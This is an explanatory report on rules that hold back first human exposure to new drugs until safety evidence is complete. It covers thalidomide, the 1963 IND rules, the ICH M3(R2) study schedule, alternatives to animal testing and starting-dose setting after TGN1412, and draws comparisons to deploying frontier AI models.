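# Gating first human exposure to a technology on completed safety evidence

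## What it means to hold back first human exposure, and where the rule began

A gate on first human exposure is a rule that nobody may expose people to a new technology until specified safety evidence is complete and someone with authority has judged it adequate. Medicines are the best-known case. In the United States, a company may not give a new drug to any volunteer until it has finished certain studies in animals and cells and filed the results with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines. The rule dates from 1963 and followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sleeping pill harmed thousands of children before birth. More recently, governments, developers and researchers have debated whether a comparable rule should apply to frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at any given time.

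Every gate has four parts: the exposure it holds back, the evidence it requires, the judge of that evidence, and the consequence of going ahead without it. A rule can fail on any of them. If the exposure is vaguely defined, a company can go ahead by calling it something else. If the rule doesn't specify the evidence, the company can submit whatever it already has. A company that judges its own evidence has an obvious interest in finding it sufficient, and companies can ignore the rule if breaking it has no consequence.

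American drug law acquired these parts piecemeal, after people had died. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold an "elixir" of sulfanilamide, a drug against bacterial infections, in a solvent similar to antifreeze. The product killed 107 people, many of them children. The law of 1906 let companies sell a drug without showing that it was safe, so the government could punish Massengill only for misbranding. An elixir by definition contains alcohol, and this product had none, as Bren (2001) explained in *FDA Consumer*. The company was fined $26,100. Congress responded to the deaths with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show evidence of safety before marketing a new drug.

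### A gate on sale and a gate on exposure

The 1938 Act put its gate at the point of sale, and most people still mean that gate when they say "FDA approval". Writers on AI often do too. For instance, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) traced the agency's power to its ability to stop companies from marketing drugs to physicians.

A gate on first human exposure comes years before a gate on sale and requires a narrower judgment. Before a drug is sold, the FDA must decide whether it is good enough for everyone whose doctor might prescribe it. Before the first human test, according to *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, the animal and other preclinical results must show that it is reasonably safe to begin testing. A country can have one gate without the other. Between 1938 and 1962, the United States had a gate on sale but almost none on human testing. *Orphans in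 the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, recounts that a company could freely send an unapproved drug to qualified investigators, provided that the label marked it as investigational.

### Thalidomide in the United States

Thalidomide was a German sedative, on sale without prescription in West Germany by 1957 and throughout Europe by 1960. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before.

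When Kelsey was reviewing applications, the FDA had sixty days to object to a drug, and if it did nothing, the drug was approved automatically. A reviewer who found gaps could write to the company that its application was incomplete. The company then had to resubmit, which restarted the sixty days. In an autobiographical account for the agency, Kelsey recalled that a reminder came on the fifty-ninth day of every review, because everyone feared that an application might slip through while somebody was "asleep at the switch".

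Kelsey, a chemist and a second pharmacologist all found gaps in the Kevadon file. Animals could swallow very large doses without ill effect, but they absorbed the drug poorly, and the reviewers worried that an illness or another medicine might raise absorption and bring out a toxicity the tests had missed. The reports from doctors, about thirty as Kelsey remembered, read more like testimonials than studies. Early in 1961, she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling of the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for a long time. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, she wanted to know what up to nine months of it might do to a fetus. Merrell had one study of women in late pregnancy and did not want to do another, and Kelsey kept sending the application back.

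All this time Americans were taking the drug. Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors on what it called an investigational basis, and Bren reported that those doctors gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. Other counts are close. *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, a 2012 FDA anniversary article, put the number of doctors at 1,200. Time's *Medicine* section reported in 1962 that Merrell had raised its own figure from an estimate of about 100 to 1,231. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gave a minimum of 207 pregnant patients.

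Little of this was research. The FDA later obtained Merrell's instructions to its detail men, the salesmen who call on doctors. According to Kelsey's FDA account, the salesmen were to present the drug as virtually approved, and their visits were meant to familiarize doctors with it. Some doctors heard that they didn't need to bother much with keeping records. Many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug, and the doctors themselves did not quite understand its status.

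The FDA also did not know how widely the tablets had been distributed. Kelsey had asked Merrell for the investigators whose patients had been on the drug for around four months or more, and received thirty or forty names. Her wording had given the company an excuse to leave out the others. On 30 November 1961 Merrell told her that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over reports of birth defects. Merrell's warning letter that December reached 37 American doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, a podcast made with historians of the case. The FDA assumed that these were all the doctors who had the drug.

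Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. In April Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just spent six weeks among the affected families in Germany, showed Kelsey photographs and case histories. The FDA then demanded a complete list of the doctors who had received the drug, and on 25 April, almost five months after the German withdrawal, it received more than a thousand names. Inspectors set out to visit them all. Some of the doctors had kept no record of which patients they had given the tablets to.

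Thalidomide deformed more than 10,000 children worldwide, and the FDA found seventeen of them in the United States. Tantibanchachai attributed all seventeen to Merrell's supposed trials, but Kelsey's FDA account is closer to the inquiry. She attributed ten to tablets from the American trials and seven or more to tablets from overseas, though elsewhere in the same account she put the overseas share at about half. Neither the worldwide nor the American total is complete, because nobody knows how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug caused, and Kelsey did not claim that the inspectors had found every living child. Still, the United States had far fewer known cases than Germany, mostly because of the gate on sale. That gate could not protect the ten or so children whose mothers took Merrell's trial tablets, because it applied only to sale.

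### The reforms of 1962 and 1963

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and misleading advertisements, but his bill had stalled. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page. Kefauver reintroduced the bill with provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another disaster like thalidomide. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

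Much of the Kefauver-Harris Amendments tightened the conditions for selling a drug. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA got 180 days to review a drug instead of 60, and a company could no longer market one just because the agency had not responded in time. The amendments also required doctors to get consent from patients who received an experimental drug, unless they thought this was not feasible or was against the patient's interests. A drug-industry spokesman said that the industry could live with that.

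The rule about first exposure came largely through regulations. Time's *Medicine* section pointed out that nothing in the new amendments could with certainty prevent a second thalidomide. But while the amendments were on their way to the White House, the FDA had drafted separate rules on human testing under powers it already had. Later accounts, including *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*, credit the requirement to the amendments themselves. Kelsey treated the amendments and the 1963 regulations as one package, which is how they worked in practice. Tantibanchachai dated the package's start to 7 February 1963, but Kelsey remembered a date around 1 June, when companies also had to file for drugs already under test.

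Kelsey thought the greatest change was that a company had to submit its reasons for believing a drug safe before it could start testing in people. The filing covered the drug's chemistry, though in less detail than an application to sell it. It also included animal studies, and the number depended on the proposed trial. The company had to state who would run the trial, what training and facilities they had, and whether the subjects would be healthy volunteers, women, children or sick patients. As it added investigators, it had to send in their names, which the FDA had lacked in 1961. It had to report alarming side effects at once and everything else at least once a year.

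The filing is the investigational new drug application, or IND. Kelsey's staff coined the initials for a "notice of claim of investigational exemption for a new drug", and that older name describes the legal position better, because the company is claiming an exemption from a prohibition. The new gate had all four parts. It held back the first dose in a person, and it required the chemistry, the animal results and the trial plan. A new FDA branch under Kelsey judged the filings, starting with twelve or thirteen physicians and two or three hundred filings. (The FDA now has 30 days to object before a trial may start.) The gate also had consequences, since the agency could stop a study and could bar an investigator who falsified records from receiving experimental drugs.

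Such a gate might not have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute's *two thalidomide disasters* quoted two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argued in 2007 that even the 1962 amendments would not have kept the drug off the American market. They said that laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage, and that an application of ordinary size might have included too few births to show it. They were discussing approval for sale, but their point about rodents applies at least as well to an IND, which relies on animal results, and thalidomide's looked reassuring. A gate can catch only the harms that its required tests can detect, and in 1960 nobody required a test on pregnant animals.

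The 1963 rules would more plausibly have helped with the scale of Merrell's distribution. Merrell would have had to name its doctors as it added them, so a thousand casual "investigators" would have been hard to hide and much quicker to warn. But this requirement took some years to work properly. In the mid-1960s companies distributed another drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, widely and with poor control, and the FDA again learned only afterwards who had received it.

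### From laboratory to public: a drug and a frontier model

A new drug is first tested for safety in nonclinical studies, which use animals, cells or computation. The company then files an investigational new drug application (IND), and if the FDA does not object, it begins phase 1, in which a few people, often healthy volunteers, take low doses under observation. Phase 2 tests more people, usually patients with the disease, to look for benefit and a suitable dose. Phase 3 involves hundreds or thousands of people. The company then uses the results to apply to market the drug, and the older gate on sale operates at this stage. First human exposure is the first dose of phase 1, normally years before the drug is sold. After thalidomide, the FDA also became wary about who took that dose. The National Academies' *Women's Participation in Clinical Studies* records that in 1977 the agency recommended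 excluding women who could become pregnant from most early trials.

A frontier model goes through a looser sequence of stages. The developer trains it on a very large body of text and other data, and in the later stages of training often pays people to rate its answers. Staff start to use it for their own work, such as writing software. Around the same time the developer, sometimes with outside testers, runs pre-release evaluations, which test the model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The developer may then offer trusted-partner access, which gives selected organisations the model before public release or instead of it. Public release is the last stage. A developer can skip some of these stages, and they overlap, so employees may be relying on a model while colleagues are still finding out what it can do.

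First human exposure on this path therefore comes well before the launch. Strictly, it may begin with the paid raters, but for most purposes internal use is the better starting point, because that is when people first act on the model's output and may first connect it to important systems. A model that can run programs and connect to the internet could also affect outsiders who have never heard of it, while its developer still classes it as internal. The AI Now Institute distinguished the users of an AI system, who choose to have it, from its subjects, the people on whom somebody uses it. Drug trials rarely expose outsiders in this way, since the volunteer's own body carries most of the risk. Pregnancy is the obvious exception, and Kelsey herself noted that a drug given to a pregnant woman exposes two people.

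Proposals to copy the FDA have tended to put the AI gate later than first human exposure. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) noted that drug and device developers need approval both before human testing and before sale. For foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products run on, it recommended requiring approval before they reach the market. For large training runs, it asked only that developers notify the regulator and share information. Under such a rule, a developer's own staff could use a model for months before it needed approval. Whether trusted partners could too would depend on how the law defined the market. A product can be widely distributed without legally being sold, as when Merrell supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors.

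## Which safety studies must be finished before each stage of human testing

Under the 1963 rules, the number of animal studies a company had to file depended on the trial it proposed. Regulators now judge how many are enough with the help of M3(R2), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry associations agree on common technical requirements. The European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009), took effect in December 2009. Japan and the United States also use the guideline. Hong Kong became ICH's 20th regulatory member on 17 November 2026, according to *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026).

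M3(R2) is guidance, so a company may do a different set of studies if it can persuade the regulator to accept them, and many of the recommendations are qualified with "generally". It mostly concerns conventional chemical drugs. For biotechnology products such as antibodies, it covers only the timing of the studies, and another ICH guideline, S6, covers which studies to do.

The schedule requires more evidence as the proposed exposure increases. Before each trial, the nonclinical studies should be adequate to show what harm might occur under that trial's conditions. A company doesn't have to show that thousands of patients could safely take a pill for years before it gives ten volunteers a single dose, but it must show more each time it asks for more people, higher doses or longer treatment.

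### What is due before the first dose

An ordinary first-in-human trial needs four kinds of results. The first comes from the safety pharmacology core battery, which tests the drug's effects on the heart and circulation, the central nervous system and breathing, because failure of any of these can kill a volunteer within minutes.

The company must also have data on exposure and metabolism: how much of the drug reached the animals' blood, how strongly it binds to plasma proteins, and how animal and human material breaks it down in the laboratory. Kelsey's reviewers found that the thalidomide file lacked this kind of data. Without exposure data, a drug could appear harmless only because the animals never absorbed it.

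Repeated-dose toxicity studies are the largest part of the package. The company doses two mammalian species, including one non-rodent (rats and dogs, for example), usually every day, and examines their blood and organs. Any drug will look safe if the doses are low enough, so M3(R2) also covers how high to go. The top dose is normally the highest the animals can tolerate. A company may stop lower if the animals already have about 50 times the exposure planned for people, if a bigger dose no longer raises the amount in the blood, or if it can't physically give them more. In most cases it may also stop at 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. In the United States, a company that relied on the 50-fold margin should generally also find, before phase 3, the dose at which toxicity prevents going higher in at least one species.

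Finally, the company needs a gene mutation assay, a laboratory test of whether the drug alters DNA. The usual one is the Ames assay, which uses bacteria. Developers of antibiotics use another test because the drug would kill the bacteria. A gene mutation assay is generally enough for a trial in which each volunteer takes a single dose. If volunteers will take repeated doses, the company must also test for chromosome damage in a mammalian system.

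Drug developers used to run separate studies that gave animals of two species one very large dose. M3(R2) no longer recommends these studies where others supply the same information, and death should not be the intended endpoint of any that are still run.

### What can wait

The remaining studies are due as the trials grow. The company must finish the full battery of genotoxicity tests, which check for damage to genes and chromosomes, before phase 2. Most of the other studies are due before phase 3. By then the company should have a fuller account of how the body absorbs, distributes and excretes the drug, laboratory data on possible interactions with other medicines, and information on what an overdose might do. If earlier results raised concerns, it should also have followed up on harm to the immune system, reactions to sunlight or potential for abuse.

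A male fertility study must also be finished before phase 3. Men can join phases 1 and 2 without one because pathologists have already examined the testes of animals in the repeated-dose studies. According to EMA's text, that examination is at least as sensitive as a fertility study for detecting toxic effects on the reproductive organs, provided the animals were dosed for at least two weeks. The rules are stricter for women who could become pregnant.

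Some safety evidence can't exist until people have taken the drug. Laboratory tests predict how humans will break it down, but only a trial shows which breakdown products, or metabolites, circulate in the blood. The company has to study a metabolite before phase 3 if it accounts for more than 10% of the drug-related material in people's blood, at levels well above any the test animals had. By then, the first volunteers will already have been exposed to it. Metabolites that belong to a class known to be harmless are exempt from this requirement.

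Carcinogenicity studies come last. A company usually submits them only with its application to sell the drug, and for certain serious diseases it may finish them after approval. Regulators ask for them earlier only if they have significant cause for concern about cancer, and a trial's length alone is not enough. A volunteer can therefore take a drug for more than six months before anyone has finished a cancer study in animals. The genotoxicity tests partly fill this gap, since they should detect drugs that cause cancer by damaging DNA. ICH has since given companies a way to avoid even the standard two-year rat study. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that a company can now argue from existing evidence that its drug is so likely, or so unlikely, to cause cancer that the rat study would add little.

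### How long the animals must take the drug

For repeated-dose studies, the length of the animal study follows the length of the human treatment. The periods below are minimums.

| Proposed human use | Rodent study | Non-rodent study |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of up to 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Trial of 2 weeks to 6 months | As long as the trial | As long as the trial |
| Trial of more than 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
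| Sale, for treatment of up to 2 weeks | 1 month | 1 month |
| Sale, for treatment of more than 2 weeks and up to 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |
| Sale, for treatment of more than 1 month and up to 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Sale, for treatment of more than 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

The animal studies required for sale are longer because more people will take the drug, with less monitoring than trial volunteers receive. The required study lengths reach their maximum at six and nine months, so a two-year trial requires no longer animal dosing than a seven-month one.

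The required length of animal studies still differs by region. The European Union accepts six-month studies in non-rodents where Japan and the United States normally expect nine months. Those two countries may also accept six months for drugs that people take only occasionally, such as migraine treatments, or for patients with a short life expectancy. In the United States, a company planning a trial of less than two weeks may run animal studies of the same length as the trial. A single-dose trial there can rely on single-dose animal studies if they include a check for delayed effects two weeks later.

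In some circumstances, a company may start a trial that will last more than three months once it has three-month data from a rodent and a non-rodent species. It must then have the complete results of the chronic studies, which last six and nine months, before any volunteer is dosed for more than three months.

This allows only a limited delay. A nine-month study has to start at least six months before the first volunteer's first dose to end by that volunteer's third month, and the company needs more time to examine the tissues and write up the results. If the study runs late, the volunteers have to stop taking the drug. For a serious or life-threatening disease, dosing may continue once the company has the complete rodent results and the main non-rodent findings. The company then has another three months to complete the microscopic examination of non-rodent tissue.

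Permission to start a trial covers only a certain amount of exposure, and the company needs more evidence to go beyond it. This makes the start of a trial less decisive than it would be with a single gate. The rolling arrangement works only because investigators control the dosing schedule, know who has taken what, and can stop dosing.

### An example: 28 days in healthy men

Suppose a company wants healthy men to take a new pill every day for 28 days. Before the first dose it must have finished:

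- the core battery on the heart and circulation, nervous system and breathing
- laboratory data on metabolism and protein binding, and measurements of how much drug reached the test animals' blood
- repeated-dose toxicity studies of at least 28 days in a rodent and a non-rodent, including an examination of the testes
- a gene mutation assay, plus a test for chromosomal damage because the men will take more than one dose.

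It also needs enough information about how the drug works, and at what doses, to choose a starting dose.

Before the trial starts, the company need not have completed the genotoxicity battery, a male fertility study, the six- and nine-month toxicity studies or any carcinogenicity study. Because the trial excludes women, it also needs no studies of the embryo or fetus. The company may know little about how the drug interacts with other medicines, and it will not yet know for certain which metabolites the men will produce.

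The required studies depend on what the company plans to do. For a single dose, it could drop the chromosome test and shorten the animal studies to two weeks. For twelve weeks of dosing, it would need twelve weeks of animal data. If it applied to sell the drug with only its month-long animal studies, they would support treatments of no more than two weeks.

### Lighter requirements for very small exposures

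Before committing to full development, a company sometimes runs a small trial to get a quick answer to a question, such as whether a drug reaches its target in the brain. M3(R2) calls these exploratory trials. They take place early in phase 1, give limited amounts of the drug to a few people, and are not meant to treat anyone or find out how much people can tolerate. Because of these limits, the company can start with less safety evidence. EMA's text describes five designs.

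| What volunteers receive | Toxicity studies in animals | Genotoxicity tests |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 100 micrograms in total | Single dose, one species | None |
| Up to five doses of no more than 100 micrograms each | 7 days, one species | None |
| One dose, which may rise into the expected treatment range | Single dose, rodent and non-rodent | Gene mutation |
| Up to 14 days in the treatment range | 2 weeks, rodent and non-rodent | Gene mutation and chromosomal damage |
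| Up to 14 days in the treatment range, with fewer non-rodents | 2 weeks in a rodent, plus a confirmatory study in a few non-rodents | Gene mutation and chromosomal damage |

The two smallest designs are microdose trials. A typical use is a scan that tracks where a trace of radioactive drug goes in the body. Some drugs act at doses as small as 100 micrograms (millionths of a gram), so an absolute limit would not be safe by itself. Each dose must also stay below a hundredth of both the amount expected to have an effect and the highest animal dose that showed no harm (the NOAEL). If a trial gives five doses, each must wash out before the next so that they don't add up.

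Starting with the single-dose design, the company also needs the core battery. The maximum dose depends on the animal results. For example, a single dose may produce up to half the exposure seen at the NOAEL in the more sensitive species, but only if doctors could detect any expected toxicity and it would be reversible.

The 14-day designs look much like an ordinary two-week trial, since both need two weeks of animal data. In the fourth design, the animals need to receive only set multiples of the planned human exposure, whereas an ordinary study would normally raise the dose until they could tolerate no more. In exchange, the human dose is capped. If neither species shows any toxicity, people may receive at most a tenth of the exposure that the animals reached. The fifth design relies on the rodent study, then tests the dose that was harmless to rodents in as few as three non-rodents. If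 it harms them, human dosing has to wait for further non-rodent studies, usually of the standard kind.

### When patients can't wait

M3(R2) loosens the schedule for life-threatening or serious diseases that have no effective treatment, such as advanced cancer, drug-resistant HIV infection and some inherited enzyme deficiencies. For these diseases, the company and the regulator decide case by case whether to shorten, postpone, omit or add particular studies. A dying patient, unlike a healthy volunteer, could benefit medically from an early start, and may lose the only chance of treatment if the company must first complete a nine-month study in dogs.

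The guideline doesn't specify how much safety evidence can be left out for a given disease. This lets regulators use their judgment, but companies can't know in advance what evidence will be accepted, and two regulators may reach different decisions. EMA's *Concept paper on the development of a reflection paper* (2026) outlines planned guidance meant to reduce this uncertainty. The guidance would cover when long toxicity studies are needed, which studies can wait, and when data from similar drugs can replace new tests.

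### The move away from animal testing since 2025

Almost all the studies on this schedule have traditionally been done in animals, but American law no longer requires this. Animal studies were a condition of licensing a drug until 2022, when the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 removed the mandate and allowed alternatives (Christensen, 2026, *The push to end animal testing is gaining steam*). Companies continued to use animals, partly because they knew that regulators would accept the results.

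On 10 April 2025, the FDA (2025) announced a plan to "phase out" its animal testing requirement for monoclonal antibodies and other drugs. That phrase was in the headline; the text said the requirement would be "reduced, refined, or potentially replaced". FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* starts with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that each bind to a particular target. It then moves to other biological products and eventually to new chemical drugs. The drugs for which companies mainly use M3(R2) would therefore be among the last affected.

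Later in 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, supplementing its version of S6, on reducing tests of certain antibodies in monkeys and other primates. Under the draft, companies that do test in animals must still choose a species in which the antibody is active, and show that it binds to its target and has the expected effect, according to BioSpace's *FDA Moves to Cut Back on Testing Antibodies on Primates*.

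A broader draft followed on 18 March 2026, covering "new approach methodologies", the regulators' name for methods that can replace or reduce animal tests. According to Mondaq's *FDA And NIH Take Actions To Reduce Reliance On Animal Testing* (2026), the FDA wants a company to establish what question a method is meant to answer, how relevant it is to human biology, how well it performs technically, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. Mondaq also noted that Congress, in a 2025 law on fees for over-the-counter drugs, urged the FDA to accept more alternatives to animal tests for certain drugs applied to the skin.

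The regulations referred to "animal tests" until 21 September 2026, when the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaced the phrase with "nonclinical tests" and also replaced related terms. The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence, so a company that drops an animal study still has to answer the question the study was for. The FDA (2026) said it would withdraw the rule if it received significant adverse comments, and would then go through the ordinary, slower procedure. On 29 September, the campaign group Rise for Animals was still pressing Congress to go further and pass another law, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0 (*FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In*, 2026).

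The FDA is also trying to speed up first trials. Its new pilot programme lets companies submit parts of an IND as they finish them, but National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* pointed out that the programme does not change the standards for starting a trial. Fierce Biotech's *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials* reported that American health officials promised in June 2026 to provide more guidance on moving away from animal models.

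Under principles from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, a product with a well-recognised pharmacological profile may enter trials without animal tests, but one that acts in a new way should still be tested in animals. The European Union's new pharmaceutical law also favours alternatives to animal tests, according to A&O Shearman's *Getting Ready For The EU Pharma Package Part 3* (2026). HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026) reported that the law was published on 3 December 2026 and will apply from December 2028.

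M3(R2) itself has not changed, and no revision appears to be planned. EMA's *Consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Non-clinical domain* (2025), which runs to the end of 2028, does not include it among the ICH projects, and *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not include it among the guidelines in progress in June. Parts of the schedule could still change without a revision to M3(R2). It takes its core battery from another guideline, S7A, and EMA plans to collect data on whether S7A needs revising. NC3Rs' *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies*, a British project still in progress, is examining whether one species could be enough for some of the long studies.

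### What would replace the animals

The FDA's plan names three main substitutes. Computer models, some using AI, would predict how a drug behaves. Laboratory models of human organs would show its effects on living tissue. These include organoids, which are small clusters of cells that grow into something like an organ, and organs-on-chips, which keep human cells alive in a small device. The third substitute is data from people who have already taken the drug, for instance in another country.

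Nobody has taken the drug before a true first-in-human trial, so the safety evidence must come from animals, cells or computer models. When a drug has already been used in people abroad, data from those people can reduce the need for animal studies, but any safety check before first human exposure must have happened in that country, if it happened at all.

Regulators have not settled how thoroughly a company must validate the new methods. Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives* reported that an FDA official, at a briefing on the March 2026 draft, said a method needed neither validation nor qualification to support an application. Both are formal processes for establishing that a method is accurate and reliable. Six months later the FDA said developers may use such methods when they are "adequately validated". The agency may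 mean that a company can make its case for one drug without getting the method certified for all drugs. M3(R2) is stricter than either statement. EMA's text lets a new laboratory method replace a standard one if it has been validated and every ICH regulator accepts it. A company that plans trials on several continents therefore has good reason to run the animal study anyway. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* also named international harmonisation as an unsolved problem, though the experts it covered thought the FDA's roadmap had made a difference in its first year.

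The evidence for the substitutes is still limited. In September 2026 the FDA published a database of 25 examples of their use from its own reviews. The examples can help companies see what reviewers have accepted, but they don't show how often the substitutes give wrong results. EMA's work plan includes workshops to help develop acceptance criteria for two of the more advanced methods, heart-on-chip tests for effects on the circulation and liver-on-chip tests for liver damage. Experts told Christensen that the new technologies can't yet answer every question for which scientists use animals. A liver chip can reveal liver damage, but tests in a whole animal may also reveal damage to an organ that nobody thought to test.

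For now, regulators are most willing to give up animal studies when they already know a good deal about how a drug works. Under the MHRA's principles, the need for these studies depends on whether the drug's action is familiar, and an official told Fierce Biotech that the FDA has more flexibility when scientists understand the drug's target well. Drugs that act in a new way, which carry the most uncertainty for the first volunteer, will probably still be tested in animals for some time.

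## How the first human dose is set, and how often animal results miss harm

After finishing the required animal studies, a company must use the results to set a dose for the first volunteer. Starting too high may injure someone, but starting too low lengthens the trial, because investigators raise the dose in steps and each step needs more volunteers. The standard American method, from the FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005), recommends an upper limit on the starting dose for trials in healthy adults. It doesn't cover vaccines, trials in patients, or how fast to raise the dose afterwards.

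### From an animal dose to a human dose

The calculation begins with the NOAEL, or no observed adverse effect level. In each animal study, this is the highest dose tested that did not significantly increase adverse effects compared with the control group. Toxicologists also count biologically important effects that fall short of statistical significance. A drug for high blood pressure is supposed to lower a dog's blood pressure, so only an excessive fall counts as adverse. As a general rule, FDA advises counting an effect if it would be unacceptable in a healthy volunteer after the first dose, but it expects experts to disagree about particular cases.

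The NOAEL also depends on which doses the company chose to test. If it tested 5, 50 and 500 milligrams per kilogram and saw harm only at 500, the NOAEL is 50, although harm might begin at 60 or at 400. If the animals showed no harm but their absorption of the drug levelled off as the dose rose, the company should use the lowest dose at which it levelled off.

The next step converts each NOAEL to a human equivalent dose. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones do, so toxicologists compare doses by body surface area instead of weight. Surface area grows roughly with weight to the power of 0.67, which gives this formula for doses in milligrams per kilogram:

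human equivalent dose = animal dose × (animal weight ÷ human weight)^0.33

In practice companies use fixed factors, which assume a person of 60 kilograms.

| Species | Multiply the animal dose by |
|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.08 |
| Rat | 0.16 |
| Rabbit | 0.32 |
| Cynomolgus or rhesus monkey | 0.32 |
| Dog | 0.54 |
| Mini-pig | 0.95 |

The evidence for this conversion comes mainly from cancer drugs. In 1966 and 1970, researchers found that toxic doses in animals and people matched fairly well when compared by body surface area. Later analyses of the same drugs found that an exponent of 0.75 fitted better than 0.67. The agency kept 0.67 because it produces lower human doses. It acknowledged that no data show the best way to convert a NOAEL, which is by definition a dose that did no harm.

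The company then chooses the most appropriate species. Without other information, that is the one with the lowest human equivalent dose. Suppose the NOAEL is 20 milligrams per kilogram in rats and 10 in dogs. The human equivalents are 3.2 for the rat and 5.4 for the dog, so the company would use the rat figure, even though rats appear to tolerate twice as much. It can choose another species if it has reason to think that animal resembles people more closely for this drug. In one case, the rat was the more relevant species, but the calculation used the dog because dogs developed heart damage that doctors could not have monitored in a trial.

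Finally, the company divides by a safety factor, normally at least 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals and because some harms, such as headaches or disturbed states of mind, are hard to detect in animals that can't report them. In the example, dividing 3.2 by 10 gives a maximum starting dose of 0.32 milligrams per kilogram, or about 19 milligrams for a 60-kilogram volunteer.

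The factor of ten is set by custom, not measurement. The company should use a larger factor if animals died without explanation, if the damage was irreversible or came without warning signs, or if a small increase in dose made the toxicity much worse. It should also use a larger factor if the drug acts on a target in the body that nobody has tried to treat before. The factor can be smaller for a drug from a familiar class. The size of the adjustment is "largely a matter of judgment".

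FDA's final check was to compare the calculated starting dose with the dose that produces the drug's intended effect (the active dose). Some drugs, including monoclonal antibodies, may cause harm when that effect is too strong, and for them the active dose may be a better indicator of harm than the NOAEL. But the guidance did not cover how to choose an active dose, and lowering the starting dose on these grounds was optional.

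### TGN1412

TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody from the German company TeGenero. It activated T cells, which direct much of the immune response, by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. Most antibodies that act on T cells block a signal or need a second signal to work, but TGN1412 could activate the cells by itself.

Monkeys had received up to 50 milligrams per kilogram without detectable toxicity. Jennifer Sims of AstraZeneca, a member of a British industry taskforce on early trials, later calculated in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* that this NOAEL converted to a human equivalent of 16, and that a safety factor of 10 would have allowed a starting dose of 1.6 milligrams per kilogram. TeGenero chose 0.1, a safety factor of 160. British and German regulators accepted the plan.

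Read literally, the American guidance would have allowed an even higher dose. Its surface-area factors don't apply to proteins heavier than 100,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) that are given directly into a blood vessel. For these, companies should assume that people and animals tolerate the same dose per kilogram. TGN1412 weighed about 150,000 daltons, so its human equivalent dose would have been 50 milligrams per kilogram. Its maximum starting dose would have been 5 milligrams per kilogram, fifty times what the volunteers received.

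On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received the drug TGN1412 and two received a placebo at a private trials unit on the premises of Northwick Park Hospital in London. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that about an hour after their infusions, the six men given the drug developed severe headaches, back pain and shivering, followed by fever and falling blood pressure. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to signal to one another. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. The hospital's intensive care doctors kept them alive, and two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

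The drug was not contaminated, and the unit had given the dose in the protocol. The British government appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, which estimated how much of the men's CD28 the drug had occupied. Such an estimate needs the drug's concentration in the blood and its dissociation constant, the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. If there is much more drug than receptor, the fraction occupied is roughly:

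concentration ÷ (concentration + dissociation constant)

A 70-kilogram man who receives 0.1 milligrams per kilogram gets 7 milligrams of antibody. Spread through 2.5 litres of plasma, that dose reaches a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar. With the dissociation constant of 1.88 nanomolar that Sims gave, the formula gives a receptor occupancy of about 91%. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* gives the Expert Scientific Group's range as 86.2% to 90.9%. It also reports that occupancy measured on cells under the same conditions was about 45% to 80%, so even at the bottom of that range, the first dose engaged nearly half of the receptors.

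The danger of high receptor occupancy depends on what the drug does to the receptor. Sims thought a first dose that occupies 90% of receptors might be reasonable for a drug that blocks them, since a blocked receptor does nothing. She considered less than 10% more appropriate for a drug that activates CD28.

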